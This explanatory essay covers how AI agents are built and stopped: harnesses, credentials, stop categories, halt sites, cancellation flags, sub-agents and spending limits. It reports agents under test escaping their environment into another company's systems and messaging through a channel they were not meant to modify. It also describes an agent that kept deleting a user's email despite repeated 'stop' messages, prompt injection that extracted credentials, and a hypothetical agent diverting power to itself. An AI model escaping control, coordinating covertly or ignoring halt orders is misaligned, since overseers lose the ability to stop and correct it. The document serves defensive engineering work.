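# Stopping a running AI agent: kill switches, session monitoring, human review and their limits

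## What is running when an AI agent runs

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a database or sending a payment, and chooses each action based on the result of the previous one. It has two main parts. The model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. The agent program, which software engineers usually call a harness, is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes this distinction in the glossary for its coding agent: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

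The two parts often run on different computers under different owners. They also rely on passwords and keys, outside services and sometimes other agents. Anyone who wants to stop an agent has to disable at least one of these pieces, and first has to know which ones they can disable.

Stopping agents became a public question in the summer of 2026 because of two events described in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). In June, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable models from all users. In July, agents under test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Also in July, a member of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Perez thinks the image of a switch is misleading because an agent's activity runs across models, tools, cloud services, deployers and users, so stopping it at one point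 may leave it running at another.

### The model writes, the program acts

A model on its own can only produce text. If it writes "I have refunded your order", no money moves. To make the model part of an agent, a programmer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description of what it does and a format for its inputs. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and gives its inputs. The agent program reads the call, runs the matching code and sends the result back to the model, which never receives the code.

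Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." This is true of every developer's models, because a model only produces output. That output takes effect only when a program carries it out or a person reads it and acts on it. A chatbot without tools can still do good or harm through the people who act on what it writes.

Ordinary software always sits between a model's request and the resulting action, and it can block the action. The documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, gives the example of an agent that deletes old files. When the model's deletion request enters the record, the program halts the loop, shows a person the list of files and waits. Unless the person types "y", the program cancels the call before any files are deleted and sends the model a message that the user denied permission.

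### One refund from start to finish

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The shop is the deployer, the party that puts the agent to work, and not the developer, which trained the model. Shops could build this today. OpenAI's *Function calling* gives refunds for lost orders as an example of what a model's tools can do. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the payment company's guide to connecting agents, lists "Create refund" among the operations agents can use and marks it as needing a person's confirmation.

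In the simplest version, without that confirmation, a customer writes that the kettle she ordered never came, and the case runs as follows.

1. The agent program puts together a prompt: the shop's instructions, the descriptions of its tools (look up an order, refund an order) and the customer's message. It sends the prompt to the model.
2. The model's output is a tool call to look up the order, with the order number from the customer's message. The model's computation then ends. Nothing in it waits or keeps working in the background.
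3. The agent program runs the lookup in the shop's database. The result is that the kettle cost €40 and the carrier has reported the parcel lost.
4. The agent program sends the model everything from the first step again, with the tool call and its result added at the end. The output this time is a second tool call: refund the order.
5. The agent program sends a refund instruction to the payment company, along with a key that proves it acts for the shop. The payment company moves €40 and returns a confirmation.
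6. The agent program adds the confirmation to the record and sends the whole of it to the model once more. The model's output is now a plain message telling the customer that her money is on its way. It contains no tool call, so the loop ends and the program delivers the message.

The money moves only in step 5. At the end of step 4 the refund exists only as text, so if somebody switched off the agent program then, the customer would get nothing. If they switched it off a second later, after the payment company had acted but before the confirmation came back, the money would be gone but the agent's record would still show only a request.

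Whoever writes the program decides how much of step 5 depends on the model. OpenAI advises against having the model fill in anything the program already knows. In its example, if the program already has the order number, the refund tool should take no inputs and the program should supply the number itself. A model that goes wrong can then still trigger a refund that nobody should have paid, but it cannot refund a different order.

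### The loop

Steps 2 to 5 are what programmers call a "while" loop. In Anthropic's version, each reply from the model comes with a label that gives the reason the output ended. As long as the label is "tool use", the agent program runs the tools, sends back the results and repeats the loop. Any other label (the model has finished, hit a length limit or refused) ends the loop.

One refund needs two or three rounds, but other work needs far more. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that a single user message could trigger hundreds of tool calls. Codex sends the model the conversation so far with every request and does not rely on OpenAI's servers to store it. When the conversation gets too long for the model to take in, the program replaces it with a condensed version. The continuity of a run (one execution of an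 agent on one task) therefore comes from the record the agent program keeps, not from the model. If the program stops sending requests, the model produces no further output, so the loop is the obvious place to halt an agent.

One reply can contain several tool calls, and OpenAI tells programmers to assume that it will. A refund agent handling several complaints might request five refunds at once, and a program that halts "after the current step" may pay all five before it stops. The deployer's loop also may not be the only one. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search, on its own servers. A single request can start a second loop there, in which the model searches, reads and searches again, up to a fixed number of rounds, before the deployer's program receives a response.

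### Credentials, sub-agents and the session

The payment company in step 5 receives a request and a credential, but never deals with the model itself. The credential is a password, key or token that lets the agent program use an account, and the company pays if it is valid. Stripe offers two kinds of credential for agents. A shop can create a key with only the permissions the agent needs, so a refund agent could, for example, issue refunds but not change prices. Alternatively, a member of staff can sign in and authorise the agent. This authorisation lapses after 14 days, and an administrator can revoke it sooner. From December 2026, Stripe's server for agents no longer accepts keys that give full access to an account.

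A credential still works after the program using it stops. Anyone with a copy can use it until it expires or someone revokes it, so it matters where the credential is stored. In an early design of Anthropic's hosted agent service, code written by the model ran in the same container (a sealed-off software environment) as the credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that a hostile instruction hidden in a document only had to get the model to read its own environment, and an attacker who obtained the credentials could start new, unrestricted sessions. The engineers moved the credentials for outside services into a separate vault. A go-between program now fetches the right credential and calls the service, so neither the model nor the agent program handles the credential.

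Agents can also start other agents. An agent does this with a tool call, which creates a sub-agent with its own instructions, tools and loop. If three hundred complaints are waiting after a postal strike, the refund agent might start six sub-agents and give each of them fifty. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent in Claude Code works on its part and reports a summary to the agent that started it. An experimental feature lets several agents share a task list and send each other messages while a lead agent coordinates them.

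A session is the whole record and activity of an agent working for one user, including any further agents it starts, though Anthropic's own engineers sometimes use the word to mean only the log. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* notes that agent programs have often run inside the same container as the files they work on, in which case "when the container dies, the run dies with it." Anthropic now keeps the log outside the agent program. If the program crashes, Anthropic's service starts a fresh copy, which reads the log and carries on from the last event. This makes the system more reliable, but it also means that killing the process may no longer end the work.

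### Three arrangements

Who can stop what depends on whose machines the parts run on. Most agents fit one of three patterns, or a mixture of them.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who runs the agent program | Who holds the refund credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the developer's servers | Developer | Developer | Developer, on the shop's behalf |
| Agent program on the deployer's machine, hosted model | Developer | Shop | Shop |
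| Everything on the user's own machine | Shop | Shop | Shop |

Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a service of the first kind. The shop chooses the model, writes the instructions and picks the tools. Anthropic runs the loop, by default on its own infrastructure, and keeps the history. The shop can message the agent mid-run or interrupt it, but it does so by sending a request to Anthropic's servers, since it has no process of its own to kill. Customers can also have the agent's commands run on their own machines, and Anthropic offers a version in which the customer operates the whole agent service.

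In the second arrangement, the shop installs the agent program on its own computer, and the program sends a request over the internet each time it needs the model. Codex and Claude Code both work this way when people run them from a terminal. Without the other's consent, the shop can halt the agent by ending the process, and the developer can halt it by refusing to answer its requests. Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments* describes a setup in which Claude Code runs on a company's own machines, with the company's credentials for its code, while the model stays with Anthropic by default. All connections go outward from the company's network, so Anthropic can refuse to supply output but cannot connect to those machines to shut the process down.

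The third arrangement needs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run. Switching to it from the second takes very little work. Codex has a setting for the address it sends requests to, and one of the examples in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* is "localhost", the standard name for the computer a program is running on. Ollama (2026), which makes software for running models at home or in an office, provides a single command-line option that makes Codex use gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the user's own machine. In OpenAI's *How to run gpt-oss locally with Ollama*, the user's program sends a "dummy key" instead of a real credential for the hosted service, so the request isn't tied to an OpenAI account.

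The refund agent can otherwise stay as it was, with the same loop and tools, and the shop's key for the payment company still works. But no requests pass through the developer's servers any more, so the developer can't refuse them.

"Open-weight" describes who may run a model, not where a given copy is running. Ollama also offers the larger gpt-oss model on its own cloud servers. A shop that uses that version is in something like the second arrangement, but the host (the party that operates the machines) is Ollama instead of the developer. Whether a fully local agent needs other companies depends on its task. An agent that edits files on the shop's own disk needs nobody else, but one that issues refunds needs a payment company to accept its key every time.

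## What counts as a stop, and where it can be applied

Suppose the refund agent starts refunding customers whose parcels arrived on time. The shop's staff want to stop it, but that could mean ending its work for good, holding it while they investigate, slowing it down or taking away its ability to issue refunds. The developer could also remove the model for everyone. People often use "stop", "pause", "suspend" and "shut down" interchangeably for all of these.

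The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill Ted Lieu introduced in Congress in July, would require large developers to have separate means of stopping inference (the running of a trained model to produce output), cutting off users' access, and suspending access for a single account, user or pattern of use. In its summary of the bill, the office also mentions the ability to throttle a system.

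The terms differ in what continues and in what it takes to start again:

- A stop ends a run. The agent takes no more actions, and the work resumes only if somebody starts it again.
- A pause halts a run and keeps its state, so that it can continue later from the same point.
- A throttle slows a run down, say from two refunds a second to one a minute.
- A restriction removes one capability and leaves the rest. The refund agent could still look up orders and answer customers, but not pay them.
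- A withdrawal makes a model unavailable to the people who use it. Only the party that supplies the model can do this, and it affects every agent that depends on the model, including those that work properly.

A kill switch is any control outside the agent that halts it without needing its agreement.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines some of these more exactly, in a design for controlling agents inside companies. A pause in that design consists of the saved state of the run, a condition for continuing and an optional time limit. The run continues when the condition holds or the time runs out. If the shop pauses its agent at closing time with a one-hour limit, the agent will start paying refunds again long before anyone is back at work. Tallam uses "defer" for a wait whose deadline leads to a new decision instead of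 an automatic restart. A restriction, which Tallam calls narrowing, lets the agent continue with a strict subset of its permissions, and the system checks every later action against that subset.

Tallam also lists rollback, which returns a run to an earlier checkpoint and reverses whatever the agent has done since. This repairs damage rather than stopping the agent, and it works only for actions that can be reversed, which excludes sending an email. Tallam argues that these four interventions, together with escalating a decision and rewriting a proposed action, cover everything a control system needs. But none of them slows an agent down, and the closest to a permanent stop is an indefinite pause, so the scheme is better suited to ruling on single actions than to shutting down a run.

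### Cases that blur the definitions

If the developer stops answering the shop's requests, the agent program receives an error and keeps retrying every ten seconds. No new tool calls arrive, so the agent can't begin any new refunds, but the program may still be working through calls it received earlier. The run resumes from its record once the developer answers again, so this is only a pause, and the shop doesn't control it. The pause becomes a stop if the program quits after its twentieth attempt. A program set to fall back on a second model would continue with little delay.

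Killing the agent program may interrupt the work for only a few seconds if the service restarts crashed programs from the log, as Anthropic's does. It counts as a stop only if somebody also disables whatever restarts the program. A copy that starts without the log could do more damage than the original, because it may repeat refunds that the original already paid. Ending the lead agent's run also does not end the session if its six sub-agents are still working through their own complaints.

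Company announcements can also blur the terms. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. It paused "internal activities involving Astra" that did not meet stricter security controls, and moved the model into isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools. Development continued, as Perez points out, so by the definitions above OpenAI restricted Astra rather than pausing it.

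### Cutting the power, or winding down first

The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop for factory machines. Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial equipment, describes them in terms of the power to a machine's actuators, the parts that make it move. The categories also apply to AI agents if "power" means the ability to act, which requires a running program, a model that answers and credentials that other systems accept.

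| Stop category | In a machine | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0: uncontrolled stop | Power to the actuators goes off at once | The shop kills the program in the middle of whatever it is doing |
| 1: controlled stop, then power off | The machine comes to rest under power, and then the power goes off | The program accepts no new tool calls, waits for the refund in progress, records the result and closes its sub-agents; then the shop ends the process and cancels the key |
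| 2: controlled stop, power stays on | The machine comes to rest and remains under power | The program finishes the refund in progress and waits, with the model, the record and the key still available |

Category 0 is the fastest stop, but it can also cause harm. Perez explains that an emergency stop on an escalator takes effect immediately and can injure riders, so operators use a gentler "glide stop" for ordinary halts. A chemical plant may release toxic gas if someone cuts the power during a reaction. The harm is milder for the refund agent, where a badly timed kill can leave a completed refund recorded only as a request.

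A machine may also keep moving after the power goes off. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's zone of operation while it coasts down. Similarly, refunds that the payment company has already accepted go through after the agent's program has stopped. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* describes the same three categories in the US standard NFPA 79, and adds that a machine needs a reset to its initial state after a category 0 stop. The sensible equivalent for the shop is to compare the agent's record with the payment company's before restarting anything.

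According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a reference entry from a sensor manufacturer, categories 0 and 1 are acceptable in an emergency, while category 2 is only for changing a machine's operating mode. The same rule makes sense for agents. A paused agent still has everything it needs to act, and a mistaken click or a bug could restart it. Pausing is acceptable while a person checks a list of files before an agent deletes them, but it is a poor way to halt an agent that is emptying the shop's account.

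If there are a few seconds to spare, category 1 is usually the best choice, on two conditions. First, the agent program, or another program that supervises it, has to do the winding down. If the shop only sends the model a message asking it to finish up, whether the agent winds down depends on what the model writes next. Second, the power has to go off after a fixed time whether or not the winding down has finished, because the agent program may be the part that has gone wrong.

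Winding down aims to reach a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm and leaves nothing dangerous half done. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems in a safe state, but Perez found that none of the forty instruments in a survey, including the Act, defines the term or explains how to reach such a state. The refund agent is in a safe state when every order is either unpaid, or paid and recorded. A safe state is harder to define for other agents. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that allocates a country's electricity diverts power to its own computation and takes down the desalination plants. Halting the agent does not restore the water supply, and the plants need days to recover. Such an agent has no safe state unless something else can take over its work. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required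 developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

### Six places to halt an agent

A factory machine may have one power supply to cut. For an agent, Perez identifies six sites at which someone could impose a halt.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there achieves | What survives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Developer | The model produces no further output | Tool calls the model has already written |
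| The interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The agent loses access to a tool | The program, which may retry, use another tool or find another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud company | The program ends | The model, which still answers everyone else; the program can also start again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Developer | The model stops answering requests | The program, along with the tool calls it has already issued |
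| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | The operator loses access to processors | Processors the operator already has, since export controls govern acquisition and not operation |
| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | The equipment shuts down | Everything the agent has done elsewhere, though its logs may not survive intact |

Stopping the agent at any of these sites doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending messages, making payments, adding calendar entries and changing records. Perez doesn't present the table's order as a shutdown sequence or the six sites as a complete list. The distinction between the model and its servers matters little in practice, because a developer that hosts its own model controls both. The table's entries for who controls each site assume a hosted model; in a fully local setup, the shop would control most of them. Some researchers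 have proposed processors that stop working unless someone periodically renews their authorisation.

The events at OpenAI in July 2026 showed that controls can also be applied to the channels between agents. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software components, which OpenAI meant them to read but not modify. Closing such a channel would make it harder for the agents to coordinate, but it would count as a restriction rather than a stop because they would all keep running.

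The shop can end the refunds by acting at only two of the six sites, shutting down the program on its server and having the payment company reject the key. The model can keep running for other customers. Harder cases need several parties to act together, but Perez found no legal instrument in force that covers the servers, the processors or the power supply, and none that provides for a halt at several sites at once.

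A halt at any one site can affect few people or many. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the technology into similar levels and describes narrow and blunt options at each. On the network, an operator can block a single internet address or cut connections between many. In a data centre, it can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader measures tend to cause more collateral damage, so the analysis suggests looking for the least disruptive option, or combination of options, that will halt the incident.

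Choosing how to stop a system depends on knowing what is happening. If a malicious customer is using a commercial model, the developer can block the customer's address or restrict access to the model. If an agent has escaped from its test environment without its operator noticing, stopping it may take several broad measures and much more coordination. Feldgoise and colleagues say that whoever orders a shutdown should establish where the incident comes from, who has technical control of the right switch, how to reach them and how to verify that the halt worked. Verification is easy to neglect. As Perez reads the EU AI Act, parties must notify one another of problems, but nobody has to confirm that a system has stopped.

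Sometimes a narrower stop isn't possible. Anthropic withdrew its two models from everyone in June 2026 because the government's order barred foreign nationals and the company couldn't sort its users by nationality.

### Keeping the stop outside the agent's reasoning

Wherever a stop is applied, its mechanism should be outside the agent's reasoning loop. A stop order sent into the loop as text is just another input, and the model may not follow it. A mechanism outside the loop acts on the program, the connection or the credential, so its effect doesn't depend on what the model writes.

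An agent that decides for itself whether to stop can also obey the wrong person. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez concludes that a separate system, rather than the agent, should check who is giving the order and whether that person has the authority to give it.

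The mechanism also has to be beyond the reach of the agent's tools. If the refund agent has administrator rights on the server where its kill switch runs, it could disable the switch with a single command, even though the switch contains no AI. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in a case study of the open-source agent OpenClaw, recommends running kill switches on a separate control system that the agent cannot tamper with. Huawei's rules for its HarmonyOS operating system forbid agents from disabling the "back" key or the functions that end a process.

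Interruptibility in the full sense asks for more than an off switch. People should be able to pause an agent, redirect it, stop it and reverse its actions at any point. Redirecting means changing what the agent is doing without abandoning the whole task, for instance by telling the refund agent to leave one customer's case alone. The work falls to different parties:

- Those who build agents should provide controls of increasing strength, from throttling and pausing through isolation to termination.
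- Deployers should decide in advance how serious a problem has to be before they use each control.
- Whoever runs the environment in which the agent acts should undo the agent's effects there when necessary, as well as halting it.

No one can guarantee reversal at any point, because some actions can't be undone. The other requirements are ordinary engineering and are much easier to meet before an agent starts work than during an emergency.

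### What delay costs

Even a well-placed stop comes some time after the trouble starts, and a simple formula gives the number of actions that go through in the meantime:

N = r(d + h + s) + q

Here r is the number of actions per second, d is the time to detect the trouble, h is the time to decide what to do, and s is the time the stop takes to work. The last term, q, is the number of actions that the agent has handed to other systems and that are still waiting there when the stop takes effect.

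Suppose the refund agent makes 2 refunds a second. The staff need 30 seconds to notice the problem and another 60 to decide, the stop takes 15 seconds to work, and 40 refunds are waiting at the payment company. The total is 2 × (30 + 60 + 15) + 40 = 250 refunds, or €10,000 at €40 each.

Even a switch that worked instantly would reduce the total only to 220, while an instant decision would reduce it to 130. If software throttled the agent to one refund every ten seconds as soon as it detected the trouble, about 108 refunds would go through, and the staff would still have their full minute to think. The shop could avoid up to 40 more refunds if the payment company can cancel those in its queue.

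The formula assumes a steady rate, so it underestimates the total if the agent keeps starting sub-agents. It also counts every refund, including those that customers were owed.

People can take far longer than a minute to decide. Perez recounts that in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

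Letting software stop the agent without asking anyone would remove the time a person takes to decide, but it would also cause more needless stops. Washington's transit authority once kept quiet about its escalators' stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. A needless stop of the refund agent mostly makes customers with genuine claims wait, which is less harmful than a fall on an escalator, so the shop can set its automatic stop to trigger easily.

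## Cancelling a run, and what the cancellation leaves behind

When the shop's staff click "cancel", the click usually records a request to stop, which the refund agent's program acts on the next time it checks for one. The programmer decides how often the program checks, and the wait for the next check accounts for most of the time a stop takes to work, which is s in the delay formula.

### A stop flag checked between steps

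The request normally takes the form of a stop flag, a stored value that staff can switch on and that the agent program reads at fixed points in its loop. In outline:

```
repeat up to 50 times:
    if stop_flag is on: halt              # check A
    reply = ask the model what to do next
    if reply has no tool calls: finish
    for each tool call in reply:
        if stop_flag is on: halt          # check B
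        carry out the call
        add the result to the record
halt                                      # step limit reached
```

Programmers call this cooperative cancellation, because it works only if the program reads the flag. Suppose the model takes 6 seconds to reply, each reply requests five refunds, and each refund takes 2 seconds. If the program has only check A and staff switch the flag on just after that check, the program waits 6 seconds for the model and spends 10 seconds paying five customers before it reads the flag again, so the stop takes 16 seconds. With check B as well, the longest delay is 6 seconds and at most one more refund goes out, the one already under way when staff switched the flag on.

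The program can remove most of those 6 seconds by abandoning the request to the model. This is safe because the reply is only text. Google's toolkit for agents cancels requests to the Gemini model when a developer aborts a run. Abandoning a tool call is riskier, since the payment company may already have acted on it. Agno's *Cancelling a Run*, part of the documentation for another toolkit, warns that an operation in progress may finish after the cancellation.

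The flag has to be somewhere that staff can reach and the agent can't. The sample code in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) reads the flag from an environment variable, a setting that the operating system gives a program when it starts. That is fine for a demonstration but wouldn't work in an emergency, because a running program has its own copy of the setting and changing it elsewhere has no effect. Hemingway suggests a shared data store for real use and recommends controls that fail closed, meaning that the agent halts if it can't read the flag. However, the sample code treats a missing flag as permission to continue.

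A flag stored in the wrong place can also fail when a service runs on several machines. Version 6 of the Helix Agents toolkit kept its list of active runs in memory, so an interrupt request failed with an error if it reached a different process from the one running the agent. Version 7 writes the request to a durable store instead, as Helix Agents' *Interrupt and Resume* explains.

A stop button might not cancel the run. When a user presses stop on an agent in Slack, the workplace chat service, Slack halts the message the agent is writing and sends the agent's program a notice. According to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*, the program must then stop its own work and update the status shown to the user. If the programmer didn't write code to stop the work, the agent will keep issuing refunds after its text stops appearing.

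### Asking the model to stop

A user who sees an agent going wrong will often type "stop". If the agent program recognises this as a command, it can end the loop. Otherwise the message goes to the model as another input, and the run may continue.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta, couldn't stop an agent this way. She had connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email and was directing it from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and a description of her screenshot. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent program condensed the conversation to make it fit, and lost her instruction.

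The agent then began clearing out old messages in bulk. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and ended the program there. Her post about it had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Fortune (2026).

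It isn't clear how much she lost. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an incident database, puts the figure at hundreds of emails, but an AI system wrote that summary. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete emails. Yue's posts, as Willison quotes them, describe her inbox being deleted but give no number.

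Some models may try to resist being stopped, but this case can be explained without that. Her messages seem to have reached the agent as ordinary conversation, when the condensed record no longer contained the instruction to wait. Ending the program worked, and it didn't require the model to understand or agree to anything.

OpenClaw's developers almost immediately added more phrases that halt a run. The notes for version 2026.2.24 of OpenClaw (2026) list "stop openclaw", with any punctuation after it, and the exact words "do not do that". The notes don't mention Yue, but both phrases match messages she sent. The developers describe the change as an expansion, so a shorter list must already have existed, and a differently worded message might have worked that evening. A phrase still has to be the whole message, and "Stop don't do anything" isn't among the examples in the notes. People in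 a hurry don't choose their words carefully, so a button or a fixed command is safer than a list of phrases.

Settings determine what happens to other messages sent during a run. By default, OpenClaw includes a new message in its next call to the model. In "followup" mode, it holds the message until the current run ends, so a plea to stop deleting emails would reach the model after the deletions if it matched no stop phrase. Only "interrupt" mode aborts the run when a message arrives.

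Hosted services distinguish more clearly between steering an agent and stopping it. In OpenAI's service, a message sent to a working agent steers it, while a separate cancel event stops the current turn (one cycle of work in a session). Anthropic's hosted service has an interrupt event, which a customer can follow with a message giving new instructions. A message works better when the agent should do something different, such as skip one customer's case, but staff need the cancel or interrupt event to halt an agent that is doing damage.

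### Waiting for a safe point, or using force

A program can stop at different points after it receives a proper cancellation. Eino, an open-source toolkit for building agents, lets it stop immediately, after the current call to the model, or after all the current tool calls, according to CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*. The last option leaves the tidiest record, but every refund the model has just requested still goes through.

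Waiting can also go on forever if a tool hangs. CloudWeGo tells programmers always to combine a wait with a time limit, 5 or 10 seconds in its examples, after which the toolkit stops the agent by force. The program that requested the cancellation then learns whether it succeeded, whether the time limit forced it, or whether the agent had already finished. In the last case the cancellation had no effect, and staff should treat the whole task as done.

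Staff should also know that a run can continue after a request to stop it has been accepted. Anthropic's hosted service responds to an interrupt request as soon as it has queued the interrupt. Anthropic's *Session event stream* explains that the interrupt immediately stops a reply the model is still writing, but can take longer to apply while tools are running. The session's status remains "running" until the interrupt applies.

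If the agent program doesn't respond, someone has to end it from outside. Linux and macOS provide two signals for this. The first is a request to exit, and the programmer can write code that responds by closing files and recording results. The second ends the process immediately, before any more of its code can run. Tools that manage containers generally send the first, wait a few seconds and then send the second. This sequence matches the factory standard's controlled stop followed by loss of power, and it works only if the programmer has written code to handle the first signal.

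ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes, described a similar escalation to customers who couldn't wait for the kill switch it had demonstrated at a conference in May:

1. A user cancels the job from a menu, which needs no special rights.
2. If the agent appears stuck, an administrator terminates the underlying process.
3. The administrator then switches off the trigger that starts the agent.

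Without the third step, the next matching event could start the agent again a minute later.

### Passing the stop on to sub-agents

By default, a cancellation in CloudWeGo's toolkit affects only the main agent. Programmers can turn on an option to extend it to the sub-agents, but the guide recommends leaving the option off when in doubt. That would be a bad default for a refund agent with six sub-agents, because the sub-agents could keep issuing refunds after the cancellation, though it may be reasonable when a user has changed their mind about a question.

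Anthropic made the opposite choice for its hosted service, where an interrupt reaches every agent in the session unless the customer names one, according to Anthropic's technical reference. In Claude Code, the usual Ctrl+C cancels what the model is currently writing. To kill all background sub-agents, the user has to press a separate key combination twice within three seconds.

Sub-agents that keep running after a cancellation can do damage because they may have all the access the main agent had. In OpenAI's service, sub-agents share the main agent's files and inherit its credentials for outside tools. The main agent has a tool for interrupting them, but the tool runs only if the model requests it, and a model that has misunderstood its task may not interrupt them.

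Having every agent in the session read the same stop flag is simpler than having the lead agent pass the stop on. The program then doesn't need a complete list of sub-agents, and one that started just before the cancellation will halt at its first check. If the lead agent does have to pass the stop on, the program should first block new sub-agents, because otherwise one could start while the others are being stopped.

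A cancellation that reaches every sub-agent can still miss other work. Anthropic's hosted agents can have "workflow runs" that continue separately from the agent's current turn. An interrupt can pause a run but doesn't end it. To end the runs, Anthropic's *Session operations* advises the customer to send a message asking the agent to stop them, or to wait. A customer who doesn't want to wait therefore has to rely on the model to stop them, even though the service has a proper interrupt.

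### Automatic limits

Some stops don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. The loop above ends after fifty rounds whatever the model writes, and a program can limit spending in the same way. But programmers have to remember to set these limits. In the toolkit for building on Claude Code's loop, both rounds and spending are unlimited by default. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* recommends setting a budget for agents in real use.

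An agent may be able to run past its step limit. In the same toolkit, if a user's message is still waiting when the agent reaches the limit, the program starts a new turn for the message and restarts the count. A user who only wanted to ask what the agent was doing could therefore give it another full set of steps.

A session can slightly exceed its spending limit, for the same reason that a stop flag takes time to work. Anthropic's hosted service checks the total before each request to the model, and a request that has already started runs to completion. *Session budgets* gives the example of a session with a limit of 50 cents that pauses at 53. Each agent in a session can overshoot by one request, so with a lead agent and six sub-agents, seven requests could finish after the session reaches its limit.

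An agent and its sub-agents should all draw on one budget. Docker, whose agent software works this way, points out that separate budgets would let an agent multiply its limit by starting more sub-agents. With $5 each, the refund agent and its six sub-agents could spend $35. In Anthropic's toolkit, sub-agents' spending counts towards the total. When the total reaches the limit, the program refuses to start new sub-agents and stops those running in the background.

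A limit on the cost of running the model does not limit how much money the agent can pay out. If each refund used one cent of computation, a $5 budget would allow 500 refunds, or €20,000 at €40 each. The shop also needs a limit on the total it pays out, which the agent program or the payment company should enforce.

Programs can also watch for repetition, for instance by halting when the model requests the same tool with the same inputs three times in a row. Hemingway retells blogger Brian Hall's account of a four-agent system in which two agents sent each other messages in a loop for eleven days. Every health check showed normal operation, and nobody noticed until the $47,000 bill arrived. The story is second-hand, but it shows why one kind of limit isn't enough. A check for exact repeats may never trigger if the two models reword their messages each time. A spending limit doesn't depend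 on wording, and a $500 limit would have halted those agents in about three hours if the costs had built up evenly.

In Anthropic's hosted service, reaching a limit pauses a run rather than ending it, and the work resumes automatically when the customer raises or removes the limit. Someone adjusting the budget settings the next morning could restart the refunds by accident.

### What can still act after the agent has stopped

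Suppose the loop has ended and the model is producing nothing. Other programs may still be working on the agent's behalf.

Agents that write software often start child processes, which are programs that run alongside the agent program, such as a test server or a long script. Ending the agent program doesn't necessarily end its child processes. On Linux, an orphaned child gets a new parent and keeps running. Whoever ends the agent program should therefore end its whole group of processes, or the container that holds them. Even then, some tasks may not stop immediately. Amazon's cloud service for running scheduled workflows terminates the containers when a customer stops a workflow, but AWS's *StopWorkflowRun* warns that tasks in progress may either finish or end early. The service shows the status "stopping" until it has cleaned up, then "stopped".

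The machine an agent works on can keep running after the session ends. Runloop, which rents out such machines, tells customers that deleting a session at OpenAI does not shut down the machine at Runloop, and that they should check for leftovers after any interrupted run. Closing a terminal window may not stop the agent either. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes background sessions of Claude Code that keep running with no terminal attached.

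Scheduled work is easier to overlook, because nothing is running when staff check. OpenAI's service lets customers set up automations that start an agent at a fixed time, either in an existing conversation or in a new session each time. Cancelling the current turn would not remove runs scheduled for later. An agent with access to a computer's scheduler could also schedule runs there, outside the service.

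A cancelled run can also resume from saved state. A program built with the Eino toolkit can save its position when it stops, and on its next start it looks for that position and continues from there. An administrator who restarts the server as a precaution may therefore resume the run that staff have just cancelled. Eino has an option to stop without saving.

Finally, refunds may still be in the payment company's queue, and emails may still be on their way through a mail server. The shop has to ask each company whether it can still cancel them.

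### When an abrupt kill does more harm

Suppose the shop has an agent that moves 10,000 customer addresses from an old database to a new one, a hundred at a time. For each batch, the agent program reads the addresses into memory, deletes them from the old database and, about a second later, writes them to the new one. Halfway through the move, an employee notices that the agent is labelling some addresses with the wrong country.

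If she kills the process during that second, a hundred addresses are lost, because they had been removed from the old database, hadn't reached the new one, and existed only in the program's memory. If she instead uses a stop flag that the program checks between batches, the program takes a second or two to finish writing the current batch, then halts without losing any addresses. At worst, another hundred addresses have the wrong country, which the staff can correct.

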